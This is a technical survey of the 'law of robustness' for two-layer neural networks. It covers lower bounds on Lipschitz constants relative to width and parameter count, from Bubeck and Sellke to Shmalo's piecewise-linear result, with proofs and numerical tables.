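Bubeck and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on random labels. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and batch normalisation, which standardises the inputs of each neuron over a batch of training data. They recorded the largest gradient among 1,000 random points as a substitute for the Lipschitz constant.

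In their first experiment, Bubeck and colleagues varied the number of data points n, the dimension d and the number of neurons k, and the gradient they recorded rose with √(n/k). In the second, they fixed n = 10,000 and compared networks of width k = n with networks of width k = 10n/d. The narrower networks have about ten parameters per data point whatever the dimension, which is enough to fit the data. For them √(n/k) equals √(d/10), which grows with d, while for the wider networks it is always 1. In 1,000 dimensions, the predicted gradient is of order 10 for the narrower network, which has 100 neurons, and of order 1 for the wider one, which has 10,000. They presented the results as support for their lower bound.

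The evidence is weaker than it looks because random points can miss every region where the function is steep, as they do in the cap network. The full gradient also includes a radial component, which does not affect the Lipschitz constant on the sphere.

A more basic limitation is that the conjecture concerns every network that fits the data, while each training run produces only one. Adam was not set up to favor smooth fits in these runs. Even if the trained narrow networks are steep, a much smoother network of the same width might exist.

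Shmalo penalised the path norm during training. The data were n = 192 random points on the sphere in d = 24 dimensions with coin-flip labels, and each network had to reach a mean squared error below 1/2. Shmalo then took the largest tangential gradient over the data points and 6,000 random points.

| Neurons k | √(n/k) | Largest tangential gradient found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.83 | 5.52 | 0.152 |
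| 96 | 1.41 | 4.88 | 0.136 |
| 384 | 0.71 | 4.75 | 0.128 |

The measured slopes stay above √(n/k), but they fall by only 14% between 24 and 384 neurons, while √(n/k) falls by a factor of four. Sampling can only underestimate the slope along the sphere, so the true constants may be larger. Shmalo describes the runs as sanity checks and notes that the training did not reach the true minimum.

The small number of dimensions and the choice of penalty make a flat curve likely even if the second conjecture is true. Among 192 random points in 24 dimensions, the closest pair with opposite labels is typically about 0.8 apart, so an exact fit needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 2.5 at any width. The trained networks fit only approximately, so their constants could be somewhat lower, but there was little room for the slope to fall as the width grew. The smallest possible total weight is of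 order √n at almost every width that allows a fit, and the path norm behaves similarly, so the penalty does little to make wide networks smoother than narrow ones. A test of the rate would need many more dimensions and a penalty on the slope itself.

### Widths without a matching construction

If size is measured in parameters instead of neurons, a network with p parameters can fit the data with a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p), for p from about n log n up to about nd. With p ≈ kd, this is √(n/k). Bubeck and Sellke project the data onto a fixed subspace of dimension p/n and place one bump on each projected point, which takes only about p parameters in total. The projection shrinks distances by a factor of about √(p/(nd)), so the bumps have to be steeper by the inverse factor, which gives the Lipschitz constant above.

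Projection doesn't produce a narrow network, though, because the projected function still has n bumps, and each would take at least one neuron. Projection reduces the number of parameters per bump, whereas the second conjecture requires fewer neurons.

The rate √(n/k) also appears for average steepness. Dohmatob studied a linearised version of two-layer networks, the neural tangent regime, in which the first-layer weights move only slightly from their random starting values. With k proportional to d, the root-mean-square tangential gradient of a memorising model in the natural span of the data is at least of order √(n/k), up to logarithmic factors, and the least-squares fit achieves this order. The maximum gradient can be far larger than the average, so this result doesn't provide the missing networks either.

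Shmalo proved the lower bound for ReLU up to one logarithmic factor, so the second conjecture is now the larger open problem for that activation. According to Shmalo's July 2026 paper, it is still not known whether two-layer networks can attain √(n/k), even up to logarithmic factors, at every width well below n. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, from November 2026, cites Shmalo's bound in its review of the conjecture and mentions no newer construction.

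In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) measure robustness by the radius around each data point within which the network's answer stays constant, rather than by the Lipschitz constant. They study how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit any data set with a given radius. They find that a small radius, relative to the separation between differently labelled points, requires no more parameters than an ordinary fit, and that the number required grows with the radius. They count parameters, so their results don't determine how many neurons a single hidden layer needs.

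For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, a ReLU network with 10,000 neurons can fit the labels with a Lipschitz constant of about 4. With 1,000 neurons, the constant is conjectured to be of order 3.2, but the group construction does not work at that width, and the bound from the total weight is of order 100.

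## Lower bounds for networks with bounded weights

The first conjecture of Bubeck and colleagues is that every two-layer network that fits n generic data points with k neurons has a sphere constant of at least order √(n/k). In 2020 they proved only weaker versions. One bounds the product ‖a‖ · ‖W‖_op instead of the Lipschitz constant, another has d in place of n, and the rest cover only polynomial activations. A year later, Bubeck and Sellke proved the √(n/k) lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for networks whose weights are at most polynomially large.

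### A lower bound on the weights

Let f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_kReLU(w_k·x) be a network without biases that fits n generic data points exactly. Every product y_i f(x_i) is then 1, so

y₁f(x₁) + … + y_nf(x_n) = n.

Neuron j contributes a_j times the sum of all y_i ReLU(w_j·x_i) to this total. Because there is no bias, the length of w_j can be taken outside the ReLU. The contribution is therefore at most |a_j|‖w_j‖S, where S is the largest absolute value of

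y₁ReLU(u·x₁) + … + y_nReLU(u·x_n)

over all unit vectors u. Adding up the neurons gives

n ≤ S(|a₁|‖w₁‖ + … + |a_k|‖w_k‖).

S measures how well a single neuron can match random labels. Without the ReLU, the best u would point along y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n, and the maximum would be the length of that vector, about √n. The contraction inequality, a standard result about sums with random signs, implies that inserting the ReLU cannot raise the expected maximum. In high dimension, S stays close to its expected value, so it is almost never much above √n. The sum in brackets, which is the path norm, is therefore at least about √n. Bubeck and colleagues took this part of the proof from Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues.

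The rest takes two short inequalities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path norm is at most ‖a‖ times the square root of ‖w₁‖² + … + ‖w_k‖². No row of W is longer than ‖W‖_op, so that square root is at most √k ‖W‖_op. Hence √n ≤ √k ‖a‖ · ‖W‖_op, or

‖a‖ · ‖W‖_op ≥ √(n/k).

With 10,000 data points and 100 neurons, the product is at least about 10. Biases change this bound little. If we treat b_j as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, the inputs have length √2 and the same steps give √(n/(2k)), where W now includes the biases.

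None of this bounds L from below, because ‖a‖ · ‖W‖_op is only an upper bound on L, and neurons that cancel can make this product arbitrarily large even when L is small. The inequality does imply that the product bound cannot certify a Lipschitz constant clearly below √(n/k) for a bias-free network with k neurons that fits generic data, even if some such network has one.

### Projecting onto the weight vectors

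Bubeck and colleagues also use a different argument to bound the Lipschitz constant L itself. The output of a network with k neurons depends only on the projection of its input onto the span V of its weight vectors, and V has at most k dimensions. Suppose we pair data points with opposite labels, and let z_i be the difference between the two points of pair i. Its length is about √2. The output changes by 2 along the segment joining the two points. Since the gradient always lies in V, only the projection Pz_i of z_i onto V contributes to this change, so 2 ≤ L‖Pz_i‖.

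If V had nothing to do with the data, ‖Pz_i‖² would be about 2k/d, and L would be at least about √(2d/k). A trained network can turn V towards the data, but it cannot do so for all pairs at once. When n is at least d, the average of (e·z_i)² over the pairs is at most of order 1/d for every unit vector e. Adding this up over k perpendicular directions in V shows that the average of ‖Pz_i‖² is at most of order k/d. Some pair must be at or below the average, so

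L ≥ c√(d/k).

The proof allows weights of any size and lets each neuron have its own activation, chosen after looking at the data. But the bound matches √(n/k) only if n is close to d, and it is trivial for k ≥ d. A ReLU network needs about n/d neurons to fit the data, so once n exceeds d², the bound is trivial for every ReLU network large enough to fit the data.

For polynomial activations of degree q, Bubeck and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √(n/d^(q−1)) on the Lipschitz constant over the unit ball, which matches the conjectured √(n/k) when k is about d^(q−1). For bias-free networks with ψ(t) = t², they proved a lower bound of order √(nd)/k, which exceeds √(n/k) whenever k < d.

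### The theorem of Bubeck and Sellke

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem applies beyond two-layer networks, to any class of functions with p adjustable parameters that meets two conditions. The parameters must lie in a set of diameter R, and moving them by a distance s must change the output at any input by at most Js, for some constant J. The theorem also requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, an inequality of Lévy's form, and the labels to lie between −1 and 1 and have noise level σ² > 0.

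Suppose that d is large compared with L²σ²/ε². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class with a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε satisfies

L ≥ c (ε/σ) √( nd / (p log(1 + 60RJ/ε) + log(4/δ)) ).

For fixed ε and σ, if R and J are at most polynomial in n and d, the right-hand side is of order √(nd/p) up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has p = k(d + 2) parameters, so nd/p is about n/k and the bound becomes √(n/k). A model therefore needs roughly nd parameters to have a Lipschitz constant of order 1.

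The bound also depends on the noise level. Since ε cannot exceed σ², even a perfect fit gives a lower bound of only σ√(nd/p). If 3.3% of otherwise predictable ±1 labels are flipped at random, σ is about 0.36.

### The proof

The proof is easiest to follow for coin-flip labels, where σ² = 1. The squared error of f at x_i is 1 − 2y_i f(x_i) + f(x_i)². If its average is at most 1 − ε, the average of y_i f(x_i) must be at least ε/2. A function whose average squared error is below the noise level must therefore be correlated with the labels.

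For a single function f fixed before the data are drawn, we may assume that the outputs lie between −1 and 1, because clipping them to this range improves the fit and does not increase L. Let m be the mean of f. This constant part contributes m times the average label, and the average label is about 1/√n in size. By isoperimetry, the remainder f(x_i) − m typically has size at most about L/√d. Multiplying the remainders by random signs and averaging over n points reduces this to about L/√(nd). The probability that this average reaches ε/2 is at most of order exp(−cε²nd/L²).

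For n = 10,000, d = 100 and L = 5, the typical average is 0.005. An exact fit needs an average of 1, which is 200 times as large.

A class with adjustable weights contains infinitely many functions, and the weights may depend on the data. Bubeck and Sellke therefore reduce the class to a finite list by laying a grid over the parameter set, fine enough that every parameter setting is within ε/(8J) of a grid point. The functions at these two points differ by at most ε/8 everywhere, so their mean squared errors differ by at most ε/2. The grid needs at most (1 + 60RJ/ε)^p points. To cover only the functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, one can choose grid points whose functions also satisfy this bound.

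**The union bound.** The probability that at least one function on the list fits the data is at most the length of the list times the probability for one function, or about

exp( p log(1 + 60RJ/ε) − cε²nd/L² ).

The first term in the exponent comes from the number of functions, and the second reflects how poorly a smooth function fits random labels. If the second is clearly larger, then with high probability no function in the class with Lipschitz constant at most L fits the data. A fit therefore requires L² to be at least of order ε²nd / (p log(1 + 60RJ/ε)), as the theorem states.

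Logarithms and constants weaken the bound considerably at moderate sizes. Take n = 10,000, d = 100 and k = 100, so that p = 10,200, and suppose a million values per parameter are enough for the grid. The list then has about e^140,900 functions. A single function chosen in advance fits all the labels with probability at most exp(−n(d − 1)/(4L²)), and the two exponents are equal at L ≈ 1.3. This lower bound is useless, because the closest pair of points with opposite labels already forces L to be about 2. With d = 10,000 and as many parameters as data points, the same estimate gives L ≈ 13, whereas √(nd/p) is 100.

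### Depth, shared weights and compression

The number of layers enters the proof only through J. For a network with D layers, log J grows in proportion to D, so the bound falls to √(nd/(Dp)). Bubeck and Sellke point out that the factor D disappears if the product of the layers' operator norms is at most polynomial. They know of no example in which depth allows a smoother fit with the same number of parameters. A weight that appears in many places, as in convolutional networks, counts as one parameter.

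If only s of the p parameters are nonzero, s replaces p in the bound everywhere except inside the logarithm. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that distillation, which trains a large network and then compresses it into a small one, cannot avoid the bound unless the large network is exponentially large.

### Why the weights must be bounded

The bound depends on the size of the weights only through R and J, which appear only inside a logarithm. Weights as large as a fixed power of n and d therefore weaken it by at most a logarithmic factor. The theorem covers even the very steep ReLU fit of Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, which has weights of order n√d. But if R may be as large as e^n, the logarithm is at least n and the bound is at most √(d/p), which is below 1 for every two-layer network. With no limit on R, the proof fails because no finite grid covers the parameters.

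The restriction to bounded weights is necessary for general classes. One can put close approximations of all smooth functions on a long list and let a single parameter give the position on the list. This class has p = 1 and contains a smooth fit to almost any data. Specific classes may not need the restriction, because very different weights can give nearly the same function, so a short list of functions might exist even where no finite grid of parameters does. Shmalo's 2026 proof for piecewise-linear activations uses such a list.

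Bubeck and Sellke turn this trick into a three-layer neural network. They first divide the sphere into 2^d regions according to which coordinates of the input are positive. They then remove a thin strip around each boundary, where the corresponding coordinate has absolute value at most 1/(100d^(3/2)). Together the strips take up at most a tenth of the sphere. If n is at most 2^d/100, then with high probability at least three quarters of the data points lie outside the strips and share their region with no other data point.

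Outside the strips, points in different regions are at least 1/(50d^(3/2)) apart. So for every assignment of +1 or −1 to the regions, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 100d^(3/2) takes the assigned values outside the strips. There are 2^(2^d) assignments, and at least one of the resulting functions gives the correct label at three quarters of the data points.

Bubeck and Sellke use the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem to write all these functions as one network. By this theorem, every continuous function of d variables can be built from continuous one-variable functions and addition, as a two-layer network. The one-variable function depends on the function being built, so they place all the pieces far apart on the number line and use the result as a single activation function. Fixed biases determine which piece a neuron uses. The only adjustable parameter, a, controls the weights of the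 last layer. Setting a to the whole number ℓ switches on function number ℓ and turns off all the others.

For d = 40 and n = 2^40/100 (about 11 billion), the constant is at most about 25,000, while √(nd/p) with p = 1 is about 660,000. The gap grows exponentially with d. The theorem still holds because *a* must range up to 2^(2^d), whose logarithm is larger than n.

The counterexample is artificial. Its activation function is so complicated that Bubeck and Sellke cannot describe it explicitly, and they leave open whether three-layer ReLU networks can do the same. The 2020 conjecture also does not cover the counterexample, which has one layer too many.

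### What the theorem left open

The original conjecture allows weights of any size, and Bubeck and Sellke state that "our result does not actually prove their conjecture". Later papers still often treat it as settled by their work or even earlier. More and colleagues, for example, write that the 2020 paper formulated and proved the trade-off for two-layer networks, but that paper proved only the partial results above. The case of arbitrary weights stayed open until Shmalo treated piecewise-linear activations.

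Another slip is in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, by Wu, Huang and Zhang, which gives the conjectured bound as √(n/p), where p is the number of parameters. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured √(n/k), where k is the number of neurons. Their bound is larger by a factor of about √d.

### A bound from Rademacher complexity

Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, took another route at about the same time. They use the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions, which is the expected value of the best average of y_i f(x_i) that any function in the class achieves when the labels y_i are coin flips. For bias-free two-layer networks with ‖a‖ ≤ A and every ‖w_j‖ ≤ B, they show that any close fit to generic data satisfies

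L ≥ (0.007/(AB)) √(n/k).

The paper describes this as a resolution of the conjecture for bounded weights. It would be one if A and B were fixed numbers, but the weight-norm proof rules that out. The path norm of such a network is at most √k AB, and an exact fit requires a path norm of about √n. So AB is at least about √(n/k), and the right-hand side never exceeds about 0.007.

This difficulty affects the whole method, because a class that can fit coin-flip labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, whether its functions are smooth or steep. Husain and Balle's lower bound is a small constant divided by a version of this complexity, so it stays small for every class that can fit the data. They also infer that deep networks under the weight limits they impose need on the order of log n layers to have a Lipschitz constant of order 1. By the same reasoning, such networks need that many layers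 to fit coin-flip labels at all.

Bubeck and Sellke also give a version of their theorem in terms of Rademacher complexity, where they compute the complexity only for the functions in the class with Lipschitz constant at most L. By isoperimetry, this complexity is proportional to L√(p/(nd)), up to logarithms, as long as this term dominates. Fitting random labels requires a complexity of order 1, so solving for L gives √(nd/p) again.

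### Data without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues dropped the isoperimetry assumption, allowing any data distribution on the unit ball and any norm for measuring distance. The values of a function with Lipschitz constant L can then vary by order L instead of L/√d, so the bound loses its factor of √d and becomes order ε√(n/p), up to logarithms.

This bound gives little information. When outputs lie between −1 and 1, the average of y_i f(x_i) for a fixed function is only about 1/√n, however steep the function is. The covering argument then shows that a class can fit the data below the noise level only if p, times the usual logarithm, is at least of order ε²n. For every such class, ε√(n/p) with its logarithm is therefore at most a constant. Wu and colleagues suggest that order n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on some data. That may be true for some distributions, but a weaker lower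 bound is not evidence for it, and the theorem of Bubeck and Sellke rules it out for generic data.

Their other bound holds for all functions, with no restriction on parameters or weights. Fitting data below the noise level forces L to be at least of order εn^(1/d), because typical neighbours among n points in a d-dimensional ball are at most about n^(−1/d) apart, and noise gives many of them different labels. For n = 60,000, n^(1/d) is 3.0 if d = 10, but only 1.01 if d = 784. The proof also divides the bound by a constant of more than 700, so the bound matters only when n is exponentially large in d.

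Wu and colleagues conclude that very large data sets can hurt robustness, and they suggest using less data or adding input coordinates that spread the points out. Their conclusion applies to methods that fit the noise. Neither their two bounds nor the theorem of Bubeck and Sellke applies to a method that stops at the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note this exception and cite experiments from 2020 in which stopping adversarial training early helped.

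### Other losses

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct class, and not squared error. Bubeck and Sellke sketch an extension to any loss that changes at a bounded rate with the output, for networks with one output. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, treat several outputs and a family of losses called Bregman divergences, which includes both squared error and cross-entropy. Given a convex function φ, the divergence between a label y and a prediction z is

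φ(y) − φ(z) − ∇φ(z)·(y − z),

the amount by which φ(y) lies above the tangent to φ at z. For φ(y) = ‖y‖² this is ‖y − z‖².

What these losses share is the best prediction. For each of them it is the average label given the input, so the noise level is again a property of the data alone. For coin-flip labels and cross-entropy, the noise level is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Das, Batra and Srivastava split the loss into parts as one splits a squared error into bias and variance, and only one of these parts requires isoperimetry. With K outputs, they obtain

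L ≥ c (ε/K) √(nd/p),

up to logarithms and factors that depend on φ.

Those factors restrict the result for cross-entropy. The logarithm becomes infinitely steep at 0, so both the true and the predicted class probabilities must stay above some positive number α. The bound in the general theorem shrinks in proportion to α, although the paper separately proves a sharper version for cross-entropy. A network trained for a long time tends to output probabilities very close to 0 and 1, where the general bound is weakest. L is the Lipschitz constant of the predicted probabilities. The constant of the raw scores is at least as large, because converting scores to probabilities never increases distances.

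The table compares the bounds for n = 10,000, d = 100, k = 100 and p = 10,200. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Functions | Inputs | Lower bound on L | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, projection | k neurons, any weights | Generic, n ≥ d | √(d/k) | 1 |
| Bubeck and Sellke | p parameters of polynomial size | Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 9.9 |
| Husain and Balle | k neurons, ‖a‖ ≤ A, ‖w_j‖ ≤ B | Generic, equal classes | √(n/k)/(AB) | At most about 1 |
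| Wu and colleagues, with parameters | p parameters of polynomial size | Any in the unit ball | √(n/p) | 0.99 |
| Wu and colleagues, all functions | Any | Any in the unit ball | n^(1/d) | 1.1 |
| Das, Batra and Srivastava | p parameters of polynomial size, K outputs | Isoperimetry | √(nd/p)/K | 9.9 for K = 1 |

### MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke tried to apply their theorem to MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". In experiments by Madry and colleagues (2018), accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The theorem suggests that a smooth fit needs about nd parameters. Taking d as the 784 pixels gives 47 million. But digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension between 15 and 150,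 which gives 1 to 10 million. This is closer to the experiments than the 60,000 given by the usual rule of one parameter per data point.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke take 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 numbers in an image, and estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion, so Bubeck and Sellke raise the possibility that there were no robust ImageNet models simply because the networks were too small.

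The ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. With the published estimate of about 40, nd is 560 million, well within the range of the networks considered too small. The scale of the data also matters, so it is unclear which value is right. The CIFAR-10 evidence is just as ambiguous. Wu and colleagues note that a model with a million parameters can fit the dataset's 50,000 images robustly, and take this as support for p ≈ n. If the effective dimension were 20, the result would agree equally well with p ≈ nd.

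The comparison needs further assumptions. The labels of photographs contain little true noise, so Bubeck and Sellke treat the part of the task that good models get wrong as if it were noise. The theorem relates training error to the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance, but the experiments measured accuracy on test images under attacks that limited the largest change in any pixel.

Even if all these assumptions held, having nd parameters would not guarantee that a network is robust. The theorem gives only a lower bound on L, and ordinary training can fail to find the smooth fits that a larger network allows, as happened in the experiments of Vardi and colleagues.

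## Lower bounds with no limit on the weights

Large weights do not have to make a function steep. The network

1,000,000 ReLU(x₁) − 999,999 ReLU(x₁)

computes ReLU(x₁), which a single neuron with small weights also computes. This kind of cancellation is what makes arbitrary weights hard to handle. Without a limit on the weights, the grid of parameters in the proof by Bubeck and Sellke would have to extend forever and also become finer as the weights grow. Tilting the first neuron's weight vector by a millionth can already change the output by 1.

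Their counterexample shows that a three-layer network with unlimited weights can have an L below the lower bound. For two layers, the question is whether huge weights that nearly cancel can produce smooth functions that moderate weights cannot. If huge weights add no such functions, one can make a finite list of functions instead of a grid of parameters. In July 2026, Shmalo showed that this works for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation.

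### The theorem

Suppose that the n inputs are uniformly random points on the unit sphere with d ≥ 3, and that the labels lie between −1 and 1 and have noise level σ² > 0. Choose a number ε between 0 and σ² and a failure probability δ, and let n be at least C log(8/δ)/ε². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ReLU network with k neurons and a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε satisfies

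L ≥ cε √( n / ((k + 1) log(C(k + 1)nd/ε)) ).

Here L is the sphere constant, c and C are fixed positive numbers, and the weights and biases can have any size. The network may also add a linear function of the input to its output. If the activation has K linear pieces instead of two, (K − 1)k replaces k.

For coin-flip labels, this bound is the conjectured √(n/k) divided by about √log(knd). A network with a sphere constant of order 1 therefore needs at least about n/log(nd) neurons, close to one per data point. With n = 10,000, d = 100 and k = 100, the logarithm lowers the bound from 10 to 2.3, not counting the unknown factor c. This adds little to the bound of about 2 from the closest pair of opposite labels. With n = 10⁸, d = 10⁵ and k = 10⁴, the logarithm lowers the bound from 100 to 16.

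### Crossing a kink

The proof begins with the rewriting that also gives the kink bound for a single network. On the sphere, this turns the network into a linear function plus a constant and a sum of terms α_j ReLU(u_j·x − t_j) with distinct kinks, where u_j has length 1 and 0 ≤ t_j < 1. Other piecewise-linear activations need one extra step. For example, the activation that cuts numbers off at −1 and 1 equals

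−1 + ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1),

so each of its neurons turns into two ReLU neurons and a constant.

Merging neurons with the same kink removes the cancellation in the opening example, where both neurons have their kink at x₁ = 0. Neurons with different kinks might still cancel. Shmalo's main lemma, which is the kink bound in another form, limits how far they can do so. If d ≥ 3, every term satisfies

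|α_j|√(1 − t_j²) ≤ 2L.

To see why, pick one term, with coefficient α, direction u and threshold t. Its kink is the set of points on the sphere where u·x = t. In three dimensions, this is a circle. The other kinks are different circles, and each crosses it in at most two points, so in a network with 1,000 kinks, at most 1,998 points of the chosen circle lie on another kink. In higher dimensions, the kink is a sphere of dimension d − 2, and each of the others meets it in a set of lower dimension. So there is always a point x* that lies on the chosen kink and on no other.

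The direction

ξ = (u − t x*)/√(1 − t²)

has length 1 and is perpendicular to x*, so it points along the surface. Moving from x* in this direction along a great circle, one reaches the point cos(s) x* + sin(s) ξ after an arc of length s. There, the input of the chosen neuron is

u·x − t = √(1 − t²) sin s − t(1 − cos s).

This is 0 at s = 0 and increases there at the rate √(1 − t²). The neuron is therefore off just before x* and on just after it, and its slope jumps from 0 to α√(1 − t²). No other neuron switches near x*, so the rest of the network has a well-defined slope β at x*. The slope of f therefore jumps from β to β + α√(1 − t²). Both slopes are at most L in absolute value, so they differ by at most 2L.

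The network 10,000 ReLU(x₁) − 10,000 ReLU(x₁ − 0.0001) illustrates the lemma. Its two neurons nearly cancel, so the function is 0 when x₁ ≤ 0 and 1 when x₁ ≥ 0.0001. But between the kinks only the first neuron is on, and the function climbs with a slope of about 10,000. Shmalo also tested the lemma on random networks with up to 20 neurons in up to 10 dimensions, some with such nearly cancelling pairs added. In all 27 trials, the measured Lipschitz constant was at least half the largest coefficient. These tests used the version of the lemma for a ball, where the path across the kink is a straight line and the bound is |α_j| ≤ 2L.

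### From bounded kinks to a finite list

The linear part v·x and the constant term could still be large, so the proof has to bound them too. A network that fits the data has a squared error of at most 1 at some data point, so its output there is at most 2 in absolute value. No two points of the sphere are more than 2 apart, so |f| ≤ 2 + 2L on the whole sphere. The average of f(x)x over the sphere is then a vector of length at most 2 + 2L. This vector equals v/d plus a multiple of each u_j, and the lemma implies that each multiple is at most 2L in size. Hence

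‖v‖ ≤ d(2 + 2L + 2Lk).

Evaluating f at any one point now also gives a bound on the constant term.

The lemma allows α_j to be very large if t_j is close to 1, but the neuron is then active only in a tiny cap. Its output there is at most |α_j|(1 − t_j), which is below 2L√(1 − t_j). For L = 5 and t_j = 0.999999, the coefficient can be as large as 7,000, but the output stays below 0.01. The proof drops the narrowest caps, whose combined effect is negligible, and uses a finer grid for the remaining narrow ones.

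Altogether, a list of at most about

exp( Ckd log(Ckd(2 + L)/ε) )

functions comes within a small fraction of ε of every network with k neurons and sphere constant at most L that fits the data. The original weights do not appear in this count. From here, Shmalo follows Bubeck and Sellke. A single function chosen in advance fits the labels with probability at most about exp(−cε²nd/L²), so the list can contain a fit only if kd log(knd/ε) is at least of order ε²nd/L². The factor d cancels, and solving for L gives the theorem.

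Concentration of measure helps only when L is below about √d. For larger L, the proof uses the weaker fact that one can clip the outputs to [−1, 1]. This case arises only for widths below about n/d, where a ReLU network has too few parameters to fit the data anyway.

For Gaussian inputs, the theorem bounds the Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius 2 if d ≥ 2 log(8n/δ). The proof works for any distribution that has the same kind of concentration and whose inputs almost always fall inside that ball.

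### Counting kinks instead of neurons

The width matters in this proof only because it limits the number of kinks, so Shmalo proves a second version that replaces k with the number of distinct kinks left after the rewriting. If n is at least C log(8n/δ)/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ this bound holds simultaneously for all two-layer piecewise-linear networks with at most n kinks, whatever their width. Extra neurons lower the bound only if they add new kinks, so a network whose million neurons share 100 kinks has the same lower bound as a network with 100 neurons.

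The kink count also applies to networks with shared weights. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions in an image. Written as a weight vector over the whole image, the filter is different at each position, so each position can add a kink. With ReLU, F filters applied at S positions give up to FS kinks.

This can make the bound much weaker than one based on parameters. Suppose a network applies ten 5 × 5 filters at all 576 positions in a 28 × 28 image and has a separate output weight for each result. It has up to 5,760 kinks and 6,020 parameters, 260 of them in the filters. For 5,000 generic data points with d = 784, the kink count gives √(5,000/5,760) ≈ 0.9, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem gives √(nd/p) ≈ 26, but only for weights of polynomial size.

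For a network with r outputs, at least one output accounts for a share ε/r of the total improvement on the noise level. Applying the theorem to that output gives a bound smaller by a factor of r.

### Why the lemma fails on the circle

On the circle, where a kink is only a pair of points, the kinks of different neurons can cancel. In one instance of Shmalo's construction, four neurons are active on the following arcs:

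| Neuron | Sign of α | Start of arc | End of arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | −30° | 30° |
| 2 | − | −28° | 30° |
| 3 | + | −28° | 28° |
| 4 | − | −30° | 28° |

Suppose the coefficients make each neuron's slope jump by 1,000 at both ends of its arc. One positive and one negative neuron have an endpoint at each of the angles −30°, −28°, 28° and 30°, so all the jumps cancel and the sum has no kinks. Because the arcs are almost the same, the neurons also nearly cancel between these angles. The slope of the sum along the circle never exceeds about 2.5, although the lemma would imply a Lipschitz constant of at least 500. Moving −28° and 28° closer to −30° and 30° makes the sum as flat as we like.

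In three dimensions, the kinks of the same four neurons are circles, which cross only at isolated points. The jump of 1,000 remains everywhere else on each kink, so the sphere constant is at least 500.

The conjectured bound still holds in this case, although the proof fails. Among n random points on a circle, about n/2 pairs of neighbours have opposite labels. The arcs between them add up to at most 2π, so at least one such pair is at most about 4π/n apart. An exact fit must change by 2 over that distance, so L is at least about n/(2π), which is far above √(n/k) for large n.

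### Why smooth activations need another proof

For a smooth activation ψ, two neurons with nearly identical inputs can compute

[ψ(u·x + η) − ψ(u·x)]/η,

where u has length 1 and η is a small positive number. Their output weights are 1/η and −1/η. As η shrinks, the weights grow without limit, but the function approaches ψ′(u·x), the derivative of the activation. Take the softplus activation log(1 + e^t), a smooth version of ReLU. With η = 0.001, the output weights are ±1,000, yet the slope of the function never exceeds 1/4. With ReLU, the same two neurons give a slope of 1,000 between their kinks.

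A small Lipschitz constant therefore does not bound the weights of a smooth network, even after merging neurons that coincide. This does not contradict the conjecture, because the functions produced this way may still be too few to fit random labels.

In a supplementary note, Shmalo avoids the problem for networks whose neurons all point in the same direction u. The output is a function of the single number u·x, so one can bound that function's slope without considering the individual neurons. For any Lipschitz activation and any number of neurons, such a network fits the data below the noise level only if L is at least of order ε min(√n, d).

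### Every activation, but few neurons

For very narrow networks, a different argument covers every Lipschitz activation, including one chosen after seeing the data. Like the projection argument of Bubeck and colleagues, it uses the fact that the output depends only on the projection of x onto the span of the weight vectors, which has at most k + 1 dimensions if the network also has a linear term. When n points are projected onto so few dimensions, some points with opposite labels must land close together.

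Two such points, x and y, may be far apart on the sphere. To compare their outputs, Shmalo constructs a third point y′ on the sphere with the same projection as y, so f(y′) = f(y). The rest of y′ points in the same direction as the rest of x. If both projections have length at most 1/2, the distance from x to y′ is at most 2r, where r is the distance between the two projections. If x and y have opposite labels and f fits them exactly, f changes by 2 between x and y′, so L ≥ 1/r.

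The weight vectors can depend on the data, so the proof must show that a close pair with different labels exists for every possible projection at once. A finite list of about exp(Ckd log(nd)) projections is enough to approximate all of them. For any one projection with m close pairs, the probability that every pair has matching labels is 2^(-m). A union bound over the list therefore works if m exceeds a constant multiple of kd log(nd).

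A simple way to find close pairs is to divide the space of projections into about n/8 cells. If n is at least of order d log n + kd and k is at most a small fraction of d, this gives

L ≥ c n^(1/(k+1))/√(k + 1).

For one neuron, the bound is of order √n, as conjectured, with no logarithm.

Two further observations make the bound much stronger. A projection typically has length only about √((k + 1)/d), so the points are more crowded than the cell argument assumes. Also, n points form about n²/2 pairs, so the closest pairs are much closer together than typical neighbours. For d ≥ C(k + 1), n ≥ C(k + 1)d log(nd) and k + 1 ≤ c log n, the result is

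L ≥ (c√d/(k + 1)) · (n²/((k + 1)d log(nd)))^(1/(k+1)).

The table gives this bound, up to constant factors, for one, two and three neurons when n = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000.

| Neurons | Order of the lower bound | Further condition for reaching √(n/k) | Value | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n/√log(nd) | None | 220,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | d^(1/6) n^(2/3)/log(nd)^(1/3) | None | 11,500 | 707 |
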